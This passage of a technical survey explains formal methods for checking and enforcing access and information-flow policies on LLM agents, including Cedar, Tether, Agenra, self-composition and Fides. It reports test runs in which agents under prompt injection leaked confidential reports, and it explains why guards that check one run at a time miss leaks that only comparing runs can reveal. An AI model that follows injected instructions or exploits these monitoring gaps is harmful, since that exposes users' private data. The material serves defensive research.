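The assistant that gave out the two salary averages obeyed its policy, but the policy contained a mistake. A much simpler mistake is also possible. A company may give a group access to a folder without noticing that Bob is a member, and a program that enforces the rules perfectly will then let Bob in. If the company writes its rules in a language with an exact meaning, a computer can search them for permissions that nobody intended.

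### Rules in Cedar

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, developed one such language, the open-source Cedar. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) summarises how it works. Each request names a principal (in Cedar, whoever makes the request), an action and a resource, and it can include context such as the time. A rule either permits or forbids the requests it covers. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule covers it and no forbid rule does.

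Suppose the project file and the restructuring plan are both in a folder for planning documents, and the company writes this rule:

```
permit (
  principal in Group::"planning",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource in Folder::"planning"
);
```

The rule gives Alice and Carol the access they need. But Bob joined the group when he began planning his team's work, so the rule also lets him read the restructuring plan.

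### Comparing two policies

To find this mistake by computer, the company also has to write down what it intended. Let W(p, d) mean that the written rules let person p read document d, and let I(p, d) mean that the intended policy does. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data true. Here it looks for values of p and d that satisfy

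W(p, d) and not I(p, d).

| Request | Written rules | Intended policy |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob or Carol reads the project file | Allow | Allow |
| Alice or Carol reads the restructuring plan | Allow | Allow |
| Bob reads the restructuring plan | Allow | Deny |

The solver returns p = Bob and d = restructuring plan. This counterexample tells the company which request to fix, and it can add a second rule:

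```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"read",
  resource == Document::"restructuring-plan"
) unless { principal in Group::"restructuring" };
```

If Alice and Carol are the only members of the new group, the solver reports that no values satisfy the formula any more. The company should also search for requests that satisfy "I(p, d) and not W(p, d)". If it had forbidden everyone to read the plan, the original formula would have no solution, but the second would show that Alice and Carol had lost their access.

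A person could check the requests in this example by hand, but real rules can also depend on times, amounts and names, which allow far too many requests to list. The solver works on the formula as a whole, so its answer covers all of them. The company can also leave group membership unspecified, so that the answer holds for people who join later. However, the solver can't detect that an administrator has put Bob in the restructuring group by mistake.

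Cedar comes with a tool that turns policies into such formulas. Its approach goes back to Zelkova, which uses an SMT solver to analyse access policies for AWS's cloud and which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described in 2018. Margrave, a tool from 2005, could already calculate the differences between two versions of an access policy.

Companies can now use Cedar to control agents through AWS's AgentCore service. According to AWS, a gateway checks each tool request against Cedar policies before the agent gets access. AWS argues that this works at scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. Cedar rules meet this condition because the solver needs no description of the language model. The rules can also give different people different permissions, since every request names its principal.

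### From ordinary language to rules

The comparison needs a precise statement of what the company intended, but most companies have only sentences in a document. Vatsa and colleagues built AutoCedar, which uses a language model to translate such sentences into Cedar and the solver to check the result.

The model first proposes a schema, which lists the kinds of people, documents and actions that the rules can mention. It then translates each requirement into a small condition, which is approved or rejected by a reviewer, either a person or another language model. AutoCedar uses the approved conditions to calculate a floor and a ceiling. The floor contains requests that the final policy must allow, and the ceiling contains all the requests that it may allow. Alice's and Carol's requests to read the restructuring plan would form its floor. If the document bars everyone else from reading the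 plan, the ceiling is the same. If the document doesn't specify whether its list of permitted readers is complete, AutoCedar refers the question to the reviewer.

The model then writes the full policy, and the solver checks that it contains the floor and stays within the ceiling. If a check fails, AutoCedar returns the counterexample to the model with an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. A policy that let Bob read the plan would exceed the ceiling, so the model would have to tighten it. The model can't change the floor or the ceiling, and after 20 failed attempts AutoCedar returns no policy.

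This feedback helped in a test of 100 tasks with ready-made limits. GPT-5.5 satisfied the limits in 85 tasks when it wrote a policy in one attempt from the description and schema, in 94 when it could retry with the solver's own messages, and in all 100 with AutoCedar's instructions. The test measures how well a model meets given limits, but the limits may be wrong.

To measure accuracy against the intended meaning, Vatsa and colleagues wrote 200 structured specifications. A program compiled each one into a reference policy, and a language model rewrote it as ordinary prose. AutoCedar received the prose and the schema. Its policy counted as correct only if the solver showed that it allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. With GPT-6-Luna, AutoCedar got 178 of the 200 right, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policies directly.

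Three of the other 22 runs did not finish. The remaining 19 produced policies that passed all of AutoCedar's checks but were wrong because the floor or ceiling was wrong. Seventeen of these, about 9% of all policies that passed, allowed access that the reference policy denied.

In an example from the paper, a musician wants her band members to be able to download her album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", the rule will let members of any band download it. The rule is valid and consistent, and it agrees with a floor and ceiling that use the same schema, so no later check can find the mistake. Similarly, "managers may read the restructuring plan for their department" would let every manager read every plan if the schema recorded who is a manager but not which department they manage.

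Vatsa and colleagues also tested AutoCedar on requirements documents for course registration, conference management and healthcare. Its schemas could express 270 of 316 test requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. With direct generation, the schemas could express 253 requests and the policies decided 109 correctly. The researchers converted the documents' annotations into test requests themselves, which involved some judgement. They have not yet tested AutoCedar with human reviewers, so it is unclear how many wrong readings a person would catch.

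*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also separates the translation from the check. A language model translates a task into a structured description, and a program turns this into a graph of data and actions. An SMT solver then checks the graph against the policy before the agent acts. FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 cases, including all 225 with structured or labelled input. In the other 576, which came from two benchmarks of agent tasks, it blocked 497 of 504 harmful tasks but also 69 of 72 harmless ones. FAVA deliberately blocks a task if the translation leaves its risk unclear. Zhang and colleagues say their formal guarantee begins only once the information is in the graph.

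### Rules with memory

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so its rules can't stop the plan from leaking through Alice's draft to Bob. To prevent that, the company needs a rule that depends on what the assistant did earlier, such as "after reading the plan, do not write to Bob".

Many developers already give their agents instructions of this kind. Zhang and colleagues examined instruction files for coding agents in public software projects and found that 90% of the projects had rules about the order of actions, such as running the tests before saving a change to the project's history. A model may ignore these instructions.

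AWS has released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier tool calls. AgentCore already supports it, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). However, such rules can miss copied information. Suppose Carol's assistant copies the plan into a notes file, then reads the notes a week later and emails Bob. A rule that checks only that day's log for the plan would allow the email, because the assistant did not open the plan that day.

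### Tether

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for coding agents that run commands on a computer, using labels that stay on files. In its sample policy, the confidentiality labels are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, from least to most strict. The agent's context window also has a label. Let T be the context's label, σ(f) the label of file f, and a ⊔ b the stricter of labels a and b. The table shows the main changes in simplified form.

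| Action | Change in labels |
|---|---|
| Read file f into the context | T becomes T ⊔ σ(f) |
| Write from the context to file f | σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T |
| Copy file f to file g | σ(g) becomes σ(f) |
| Send from the context, or upload a file | No change |

Rules in Tether's policy language can use these labels as conditions. For example, a rule can allow an upload to an outside site only if the file and the context are both Public. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, overwrites it with a sensitive inventory, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the report now has the inventory's label. It would also block the second upload if the agent had passed the inventory through several temporary files.

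A policy author can then ask whether the rules ever let the agent reach a bad state. Such a query consists of a policy, a condition on the starting state and a description of the bad state. For example, the query might ask whether a context whose label starts no stricter than Sensitive can ever become Secret. The answer must cover every sequence of actions, however long, so Sistla and colleagues use a proof by induction.

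The context's label is at most Sensitive before any action. Suppose it is still at most Sensitive after *n* actions. Only two of Tether's eleven actions change the label, reading a file and receiving data from the network, and the policy allows them only if the source's label is at most Sensitive. The context then takes the stricter of its own label and the source's, which is also at most Sensitive. The limit therefore holds after *n* + 1 actions and, by induction, after any number of actions.

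This argument is of little use if a file can lose its label when the agent copies it, so Sistla and colleagues also proved that no sequence of allowed actions can bring data marked Secret at the start into the context. For each property, a language model writes either a proof or a sequence of actions that violates it, and the proof assistant Lean checks the result. They proved seven such properties for a policy with 24 rules, including that Secret data is never sent beyond the local network.

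The policy was tested by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. In the runs whose actions Tether can fully model, it blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When Auto Mode also received Tether's rules, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs.

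Tether's perfect score applies only to attacks it can model. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content, such as whether a change to a permitted file is malicious. They also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so it may perform worse on new runs. The Lean proofs start from a list of actions that Tether infers by running each command in an isolated copy of the file system. Early versions of this step missed some ways of accessing files, and an attacking agent succeeded in 40% of tests, but it succeeded in none after two rounds of repairs.

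The tested policy protects one user's computer, and its single scale of sensitivity can't express that Carol may read the plan but not the salary file. The language allows labels with several components, so a company could add one for each principal, with the value "may know" or "may not know". Bob could then know the result of combining two files only if he may know both. Tether would also need a new action for sending email, because it identifies network destinations by host, and messages to Bob and Carol may go through the same mail server.

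### Agenra

Some permissions run out, such as permission to ask three questions about Carol's calendar for each meeting request. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such permissions and a core program, written in Lean, that checks each tool call before it runs. In the paper's main example, an agent must extract the public fields of a private report, look up a recipient's address and send the result once. The rules require the text to come from an approved redaction tool and the address from a designated directory. A failed attempt to send also uses up the permission.

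Every action needs permission from two lists, one for the user and one for the application. Lean proofs show that the core admits a call only if both lists cover it and it exceeds no limit. They also show that an argument comes from a particular tool whenever a rule requires that. A further theorem shows that confidential data can leave only through an approved release step, provided that the labels are accurate and the records of where data came from are complete.

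The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the core, or the behaviour of the tools. If the redaction tool leaves a secret in the text, the core still treats the text as public. Shivakumar and colleagues state that their result is not a noninterference theorem.

They also study the effects of editing a policy. Suppose the first permission on an agent's list lets it delete file B once, the second lets it delete file A once, and the program uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission. The remaining one covers only A, so the agent could delete A a second time but can no longer delete B. An edit that only widened a permission has therefore blocked a legitimate task as well as allowing a new action.

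Agenra can check that a new policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 edits they had written themselves. Agenra certified all 21 edits that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that did not. A certified edit can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending the report from one to two preserves every old sequence but also allows a second message.

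To check that a policy is safe, Agenra searches all event sequences up to a chosen length for a forbidden result. It also looks for at least one sequence that completes the task, because a policy that blocks everything would be safe but useless. The search for the report task took 0.8 seconds for sequences of up to six events and 154 seconds for up to eight. Tether's inductive proofs cover event sequences of any length, but someone has to find a proof for each property.

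The report policy also shows how easily an author can leave out a rule. The original version required the text to be public but did not require it to come from the redaction tool. In trials with language models, some agents proposed sending public text from another source to the correct recipient. When the researchers later replayed the calls, the original policy allowed five of these messages because they broke no written rule. The researchers' separate, hand-written check rejected all five, and so did Agenra once the missing rule was added. The new rule checks only that the text came out of the redaction tool, so an agent could still put an attacker's text through the tool and send the result.

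In the same trials, without a guard, an agent using a Qwen model sent the raw report in 15 of 20 attacked runs, and one using Hermes sent it once. With either Agenra or the handwritten check, neither agent sent it. But the Qwen agent completed only 5 of the 20 tasks and the Hermes agent 10, with or without a guard. In separate trials with Claude models, no attack on the GitHub tasks succeeded even without a guard, so those trials show no security benefit from the guards.

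Agenra's labels record how sensitive data is and what category it belongs to, but not who may know it. To protect Alice, Bob and Carol from one another, a company could create a category for the information each person must not see and a separate sending operation for each recipient. It could then forbid the operation that sends to Bob from using anything in Bob's category.

### What allowed operations can reveal

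Checking the rules shows which operations they allow, but not what someone could infer from the results. For example, if Carol's assistant uses the plan to change Bob's deadlines, Bob may be able to infer something about the plan from the new deadlines. Comparing the written rules with the intended policy finds no mistake, because both allow Bob to open the project file.

Given a label for what Bob may know, Tether could either block the assistant's change or mark the project file as forbidden to Bob. If it marks the file, Bob loses access to his own deadlines and can infer from the refusal that someone has added restricted information. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether can't guarantee noninterference, because it checks one run at a time.

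## How can one check what an observer could work out?

Before anyone uses the assistant, a company can describe everything the assistant could do and have a computer search the description for cases where Bob could infer the plan's contents, such as the leak through his deadlines.

### States, steps and a free choice

The description consists of states and the steps that lead from one to another. In a small version of the running example, the plan contains one secret bit, which is whether it cuts or keeps Bob's job. Carol has asked the assistant to update the project file, and three steps follow.

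1. The assistant either reads the plan or doesn't. If it does, the secret bit enters its context window.
2. It sets Bob's deadline to January or March.
3. Bob opens the project file and sees the deadline.

A state records the secret bit, the contents of the context window and the deadline. It is reachable if some sequence of permitted steps leads to it. Model checking automatically examines all the reachable states, or all the runs through them.

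Nobody can write down exactly how a language model decides what to do, so the formal description of the system can let the model take any action its tools permit. A guarantee that holds whichever of these actions the model takes will still hold if the model follows a prompt injection or the company replaces it with a newer one. The developers have to describe only the ordinary software around the model, such as what each tool does and who can open which file.

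This approach can produce false alarms. The search may report a leak in which the assistant sets a January deadline only when the plan cuts Bob's job, although the real language model would never do that. The developers must then restrict a design that may be harmless or accept a risk the search can't measure.

### Knowledge gained by reasoning

Epistemic model checking determines what each participant knows in each reachable state. *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (Koleini, Ritter and Ryan, 2014) uses it to check the access rules of systems with many human users. The main example is a website for reviewing conference papers. Every committee member can see how many papers each reviewer has. Members can also see which papers these are, except any they wrote themselves.

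Suppose a committee member has submitted one paper. The site shows her that a certain reviewer is assigned five papers, but she can see only four of them. The fifth must be hers, so she has identified her reviewer. She was allowed to read everything she used, and the site never showed her the assignment. An assistant could leak information in the same way by telling Bob that a folder contains twelve documents and then listing eleven.

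PoliVer, a tool presented in Koleini (2011), *Verification of Temporal-Epistemic Properties of Access Control Systems*, counts only what users can read as knowledge. This makes the check faster, but the tool misses the leak on the review site. To include what users can work out by reasoning, Koleini and colleagues give each user a local state containing the information the user can access directly. As in the earlier definition of knowledge, a user knows a fact if it is true in every reachable state where the user's local state is the same as in the current one.

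The requirement for the review site is then

AG(all papers assigned ∧ reviewer(paper, r) → ¬K_author reviewer(paper, r)).

AG means "in every state that the system can ever reach", and K_author means "the author knows that". So whenever the site has assigned all papers and r is reviewing this one, the author must not know it. The formula is called temporal-epistemic because AG concerns time and K concerns knowledge. For Bob, the corresponding requirement is

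AG(¬K_Bob cut ∧ ¬K_Bob keep).

It has two parts because Bob must not learn that his job is safe either.

Koleini and colleagues' tool builds the states from written rules about who may change or read each fact. For every user and every fact, it adds one variable for whether the user may read the fact now and another for the user's copy of it. The copy is updated with the fact while the user has permission and keeps its last value afterwards. The tool doesn't otherwise record what a user saw earlier. If Bob might remember that his deadline used to be in March, the developers have to add a variable for the old deadline.

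### Hiding variables

Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so 20 facts allow about a million states and 40 allow about a trillion. Koleini and colleagues limit this growth by abstraction. Their tool first hides every variable that the formula doesn't mention and merges states that differ only in hidden variables. It permits an action in a merged state if some values of the hidden variables would permit it. The smaller system can therefore do everything the full one can, and possibly more.

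For requirements such as "an author can never review her own paper", a proof about the smaller system also holds for the full one. If the smaller system violates the requirement, the tool replays the counterexample in the full system. If the replay fails, the tool restores some hidden variables and tries again. This always ends, because at worst the tool restores every hidden variable. On the review site, checking whether an author could identify her reviewer took two and a half minutes with this method, down from 110.

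Requirements that somebody does *not* know something are harder to check. The smaller system may contain additional states that look the same to an observer, which can make the observer seem to know less than they would in the full system. The full system may therefore violate such a requirement even if the smaller one satisfies it. The tool prompts its user to choose which hidden variables to restore and continues until it finds a real leak or has restored all the relevant ones.

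Letting the language model choose freely causes the same problem. In the three-step example, the assistant may set either deadline whatever the plan contains, so the check succeeds. But that proof doesn't protect Bob from a language model whose choice depends on the plan. For this kind of question, free choice leads to missed leaks rather than false alarms.

Epistemic model checking is therefore most useful for information that ordinary software reveals in a fixed way, such as document counts or the notice Copilot displays when it withholds an answer from a group chat. To also cover the language model's choices, the developers could repeat the check for every rule the model might follow. After reading the plan in the example, the model could follow four rules: always January, always March, January only if the plan cuts Bob's job, or January only if the plan keeps his job. Bob learns the secret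 under the last two. A realistic assistant has far too many possible rules to check separately.

### Two copies of the system

Self-composition, which Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk described in 2004, checks all these rules in one search. It combines two copies of the system, with different secrets but the same values for everything the observer may see. Ordinary model checkers and SMT solvers can then search for a way to run both copies so that the observer's views differ. These tools work even though noninterference compares two runs, because a pair of runs of the original system is a single run of the combined one.

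In the example, the plan cuts Bob's job in one copy and keeps it in the other. The assistant has two choices at each of its two steps, so each copy has four possible runs and there are sixteen pairs of runs. Bob sees different deadlines in eight of these pairs, but six of the eight make no sense as leaks. In one of the six, for instance, the assistant sets different deadlines without reading the plan in either copy, so it would have to act on a secret it had never seen.

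*Verifying Security Policies in Multi-agent Workflows with Loops* (Finkbeiner and Seidl, 2017) describes the same problem with human participants. If people in the formal model can behave arbitrarily, the search finds false leaks in which someone acts on confidential data that he couldn't access. To avoid this, the paper assumes that participants are causal, meaning that their actions can depend only on what they have observed.

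For an LLM agent, what it has observed is the text in its context window. Let w and w′ be the contents of the windows in the two copies, c and c′ the assistant's choices, and d and d′ the deadlines. The search must find a pair for which

(if w = w′ then c = c′, at every step) and d ≠ d′.

Six of the sixteen pairs satisfy the condition in brackets. In two of these, the assistant doesn't read the plan and sets the same deadline in both copies. In the other four, it reads the plan in both copies and can then choose any combination of deadlines. Bob sees a difference in two of the four, and the table shows one of them.

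| Step | The plan keeps Bob's job | The plan cuts Bob's job |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant reads the plan for Carol | "Keep" enters the window | "Cut" enters the window |
| Assistant sets Bob's deadline | March | January |
| Bob opens the project file | Sees March | Sees January |

Both runs consist entirely of permitted steps, so the leak appears only when we compare the two columns.

Suppose the surrounding program doesn't let the assistant read the plan during any task that changes the project file. Only the two pairs in which it doesn't read the plan remain, and Bob sees the same deadline in both copies of each. Since the search has covered every pair, this proves that Bob can't learn anything about the plan under the repaired design, as long as the description is accurate.

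The rule "same window, same choice" also assumes that both copies use the same random numbers and the same language model. Language models choose at random, so we treat the random numbers as an additional input. If Bob's view matches in both copies for every possible value of the random numbers, the probabilities of his views match too. The language model could differ between the copies if the company had fine-tuned it on the plan. A different plan would then have produced a different model, which could act differently with the same window.

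Under this rule, any secret in the window counts as leaked if the assistant can later write something that Bob will see. For a single conversation, the rule therefore gives nearly the same result as the participant rule, which keeps the plan out of the window whenever Bob will receive the output. The search is more useful when information can travel indirectly, for instance through a shared memory or another agent.

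### Stubborn and causal participants

Finkbeiner and Seidl studied such indirect routes on another review site. A committee member who declares a conflict of interest with a paper must not learn anything about its reviews. Members write reviews, read the other reviews of the same papers, and may then revise their own.

The analysis compares causal participants, whose actions can depend on what they have read, with stubborn ones, whose actions are the same in both runs regardless. The review site is secure if every member is stubborn, but the tool NIWO finds an attack if one member is causal. For example, two members might both review paper B, while one of them also reviews paper A, with which the other has a conflict. The member without the conflict can copy his review of paper A into his review of paper B, where his colleague reads it.

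The table shows some of the results. Each one covers any number of stubborn participants in addition to the causal ones.

| System | Causal participants | Result | Solver time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook where people read only their own data | 1 | Secure | 2.9 |
| Review site | 0 | Secure | 2.5 |
| Review site | 1 | Leak | 91.9 |
| University grades | 0 | Secure | 0.01 |
| University grades | 2 | Leak | 1.3 |

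In the university system, a student can learn about other students' grades only if at least two people conspire. A check that allowed for only one untrustworthy participant would have missed this leak.

An LLM agent that has read restricted data should count as causal. Treating it as stubborn would mean assuming that nothing it reads affects what it writes, and the analysis would miss the leak in Bob's deadlines. Something similar to the copied review can also happen with assistants. If Carol's assistant has read the plan and comments on a schedule that Bob's assistant can open, its comments can reveal the plan.

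Finkbeiner and Seidl point out that no review site can fully prevent their attack, because the member could email his colleague. The site could only make sure that nobody who reviews a paper shares another paper with someone who has a conflict with the first.

They require both runs to follow the same path through the workflow, because they expect someone outside it, such as the committee's chair, to decide when the discussion ends. This assumption doesn't suit LLM agents, which often decide for themselves when to stop. A search that assumed identical paths would miss a decision to stop that depended on a secret.

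### Permitted actions that break a policy together

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) apply self-composition to LLM agents in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. They study whether a run can pass a guard's check on every tool call and still violate the policy as a whole.

This can happen within a single run when several small disclosures add up. In one experiment, an agent built on Qwen3-30B shared calendar information for a user who had agreed to only a limited total. Without a guard, the agent exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task, it did so in 20. A guard that kept a running total stopped every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. An agent built on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, so the rate depends on the language model.

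A running total doesn't help if the leak appears only when we compare two runs. In Pandey and colleagues' main example, a scheduling assistant may tell people when its user is free but not why she is busy at other times. Two runs have the same free slots. In one, a busy slot contains an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the same busy slot contains a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free, so a guard that checks only one run at a time finds nothing wrong.

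They prove that a guard can't detect any leak of this kind if it examines runs separately and never blocks a compliant one. A single run can't violate a policy that compares runs, so the guard has to let every run pass. This holds whether the guard is a list of rules or another language model.

Despite the theorem, a guard that checks single runs can prevent the leak by blocking every message after the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar, but it would also block many harmless messages. To avoid both leaks and false alarms, a company has to compare runs or change what the assistant sees. Pandey and colleagues mention writing each message from authorised information alone, as when a small scheduling program passes on only "free" or "busy".

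### What their search covers

The program AL-Synth uses an SMT solver and no language model. Its input is a description of the agent's possible states and actions, the conditions for each action, and the policy. It searches for the shortest sequence of permitted actions that violates the policy. It can also limit the search to violations that a particular kind of guard could not detect from anything it can observe.

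Pandey and colleagues distinguish eight kinds of violation and nine levels of monitoring, from a guard that sees almost nothing to one that compares runs. On small descriptions, AL-Synth gave the same answer as an exhaustive search for all 72 combinations of violation and monitoring level. This is good evidence that they programmed the search correctly, but it doesn't show that the descriptions resemble real agents.

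The researchers also rated six published guards, including CaMeL, by the most that each design could observe. The best two covered seven of the eight kinds of violation, and none of the six covered leaks that can be detected only by comparing runs. The researchers did not run any of the guards, but this matters little for those leaks, because the theorem applies to every guard that examines runs separately and raises no false alarms.

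In another test, nine language models judged the scheduling assistant's actions one by one. Eight approved every action in all 30 trials. Kimi-K2.6 blocked an action in three trials, but it also did so in one of 30 trials with a harmless version. When the judges saw two runs together that differed only in the hidden reason, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. This was easier than the task a company would face, because the researchers had already prepared the two runs. The paper doesn't report how often the judges flagged harmless pairs.

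Two real runs can differ without a leak, since a language model may choose between two free slots at random. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples can show with certainty, for every possible agent, whether the choice depends on the secret, but sampling can still provide statistical evidence. They ran the scheduling task 80 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6, varying only the hidden reason, and found no leak, which puts the leak rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence.

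Their first analysis of these runs reported a leak. The output showed that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions and that the signal came from a count of one word. They dismissed the signal because their policy compares only certain parts of a message, such as the slots and any stated reasons. That is defensible for a policy about slots. But if the recipient could see the wording, and the wording really depended on the hidden reason, it would be a leak under noninterference. Whether an assistant passes can therefore depend on which parts of a message the policy compares.

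### What a bounded search proves

Like Agenra, AL-Synth searches runs only up to a chosen length, a method called bounded model checking. Any violation it finds is something the described system can do. If it finds none, the description has no violations up to that length but may have longer ones.

Suppose the assistant reads the plan for Carol, saves a note in shared memory, starts a conversation with Bob, loads the note and writes him an answer. This leak takes five steps, so a search of up to four steps would miss it.

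For a finite system, the search is complete once it reaches a certain length. If one copy has N states, two copies together have at most N² combined states. The shortest route to a violation never repeats a combined state, so it has fewer than N² steps. Even with 1,000 states, this limit is a million steps. On one small description, AL-Synth's search for a shortest violation took less than a tenth of a second at each length tested, up to twelve steps.

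A workflow without loops ends after a fixed number of steps, so a bounded search can cover all of it. Finkbeiner and Seidl note that a bounded search is not enough for workflows with loops, such as those of LLM agents. They instead translate the question into a logical formula that covers runs of any length. The translation always gives an answer for workflows whose rules have a certain restricted form, if the number of causal participants is fixed. They prove that no algorithm can answer the question for every such workflow if any number of participants may be causal. A company with hundreds of LLM agents could therefore use their method to check whether two or three of them could pass on a secret, but not whether any number could.

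None of these works checks an LLM agent that serves several named principals. Koleini and colleagues and Finkbeiner and Seidl cover several people with different permissions, but those people are human users of ordinary software. Pandey and colleagues study an LLM agent that acts for one user's purpose. A company could run the two-copy search once each for Alice, Bob and Carol, keeping whatever that principal may see equal in both copies. If none of the three searches finds a difference for any choice or any random numbers, the company doesn't need further searches for principals who share what they see, because their combined views can't differ either.

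## How can a running agent be held to the policy?

A company can also enforce its policy while the assistant is running. A program outside the language model records who may read each piece of information, keeps that record attached when the assistant uses the information, and checks it before the assistant sends anything out. Tether does something similar but labels information on a single scale of sensitivity. Labeling each piece with the set of people who may read it allows the method to protect several principals from one another.

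### From file to message

When the assistant opens a document, the program labels the text with the document's reader set. Anything the assistant derives from several sources gets the intersection of their reader sets, because a summary may reveal something about each source. For a summary of the restructuring plan and the project file, this gives

{Alice, Carol} ∩ {Alice, Bob, Carol} = {Alice, Carol}.

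Before a message goes out, the program checks that every recipient is in the message's reader set, so Alice can send this summary to Carol but not to Bob. The participant rule described earlier makes the same comparison before a document enters the context window, so it works only if the recipients are known in advance. With the check on outgoing messages, the assistant may read the plan first, and the label limits what it can do afterwards.

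Ordinary software can often track each value separately, but nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context window a language model used to write a given sentence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each output the combined label of everything the model received. If the assistant saves a note, the note also gets this label, and a later conversation that loads the note inherits the label's restrictions.

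### One file restricts everything after it

The table follows one conversation in which Alice uses the assistant. The salary file is the one that only Alice may open.

| Step | Who may read what the assistant writes next | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes a request | Alice, Bob, Carol | |
| The assistant reads the project file | Alice, Bob, Carol | |
| It reads the restructuring plan | Alice, Carol | |
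| It sends a summary to Carol | Alice, Carol | Allow |
| It tells Bob which room Thursday's meeting is in | Alice, Carol | Block |
| It reads the salary file | Alice | |
| It tells Carol which room the meeting is in | Alice | Block |

The room has nothing to do with the plan or the salaries, but the program can't rule out that they influenced the message. Each new source can only remove permitted readers, so by the end of a long conversation the assistant tends to be allowed to write to almost nobody.

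Costa and colleagues mention a less restrictive method from earlier work by Siddiqui and others. It identifies the earlier messages that influenced an answer and has the model rewrite the answer from those messages alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. Other systems keep restricted text out of the main context or let the agent continue after a block.

### Fides: hiding data until the model needs it

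Fides, a system by Costa and colleagues, compares each result's label with the context's label. If the result would restrict the context further, Fides stores the result and shows the model only a name for it. The model can pass this name to a tool, and the program substitutes the stored text and checks its label.

Suppose Alice asks the assistant to forward the plan to Carol and then tell Bob about the room. Forwarding a file doesn't require reading it, so the model can refer to the plan by name. The program checks that Carol may read the plan, then sends it. The plan's contents never enter the model's context, so the assistant can still write to Bob.

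If Alice wants a summary, the planning model can ask a second language model, which has no tools, to write it. Fides stores the summary under a new name with the plan's label. The planning model can also open stored text to decide what to do next, but its context then takes on the text's label.

Fides can limit how much such a decision reveals by restricting the second model to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list. The label records this restriction, and a policy may accept a yes-or-no answer where it would reject free text. Accepting such answers is reasonable against prompt injection, since they can hardly carry an attacker's instructions. It is less safe for secrecy, because a yes or no is enough to reveal whether the plan cuts Bob's job. The company would need a release rule to decide whether Bob may receive that answer.

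Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which requires that, for any given sequence of operations, restricted data not change the effects an observer can see. It doesn't cover what the observer can infer from the agent's choice of sequence. Suppose the assistant reads the plan and then sends Bob one of two stored documents that he may read, either a training brochure if the plan cuts his job or the project schedule if it doesn't. If the policy checks only the document's label, it allows either message, and Bob can infer whether the plan cuts his job. Explicit secrecy permits this leak. Noninterference would rule it out, but Costa and colleagues consider that property too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any visible action after a confidential read.

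They tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, travel, banking and Slack tasks for one user. In the attack tests, some of the data the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. The labels in these tests also recorded whether data came from a source the attacker could have altered, and the policy blocked many actions, such as payments, once such data entered the context. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o, now an old model, completed when not under attack.

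| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | Fides with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The middle column shows how much task completion can fall when the whole context has a single label. Fides recovered part of the loss, except in travel, where the policy allowed most of the necessary tools anyway and GPT-4o struggled to work with stored names. With the reasoning model o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks.

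The attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without checks and 21 times against Fides without checks. With checks, Costa and colleagues count no successes against either. AgentDojo counted three against Fides, but the researchers excluded these and similar cases after inspecting them, because the program had blocked the action, the policy allowed it or the attack had changed only some text. Their count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though some still had an effect.

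These experiments had one user facing an attacker. Costa and colleagues' definitions include reader sets for any number of people, but in the tests Fides hid data only because it was untrusted, never because of who might read it. The task figures therefore don't show how much keeping the plan from Bob would reduce the agent's task performance.

### SPA: planning before reading

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) goes further and never shows the planning model any results. For each request, the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan can call tools, have an isolated language model process text, load earlier results, display output, branch on a condition and repeat steps. A checker then calculates from the plan what label each result will have. If a tool call would break the policy, the checker rejects the whole plan. If displaying an item would break the policy, the checker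 replaces only that item with a redaction marker.

The checker also covers the leak through the choice of document. Suppose the model proposes these steps:

1. Read the restructuring plan.
2. Have the isolated model answer whether it cuts Bob's job.
3. If so, email Bob the training brochure. Otherwise, email him the project schedule.

The answer in step 2 has the reader set {Alice, Carol}. In SPA, every action inside a branch also takes on the condition's label. Both emails therefore have the reader set {Alice, Carol}, even though Bob may read either document, and the checker rejects the plan.

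SPA doesn't report the rejection to the planning model or let it retry, so within a request there is no retry loop like the one that can leak secrets in CaMeL. Its checker also uses labels rather than contents, so a rejection in this example doesn't depend on the text of the restructuring plan.

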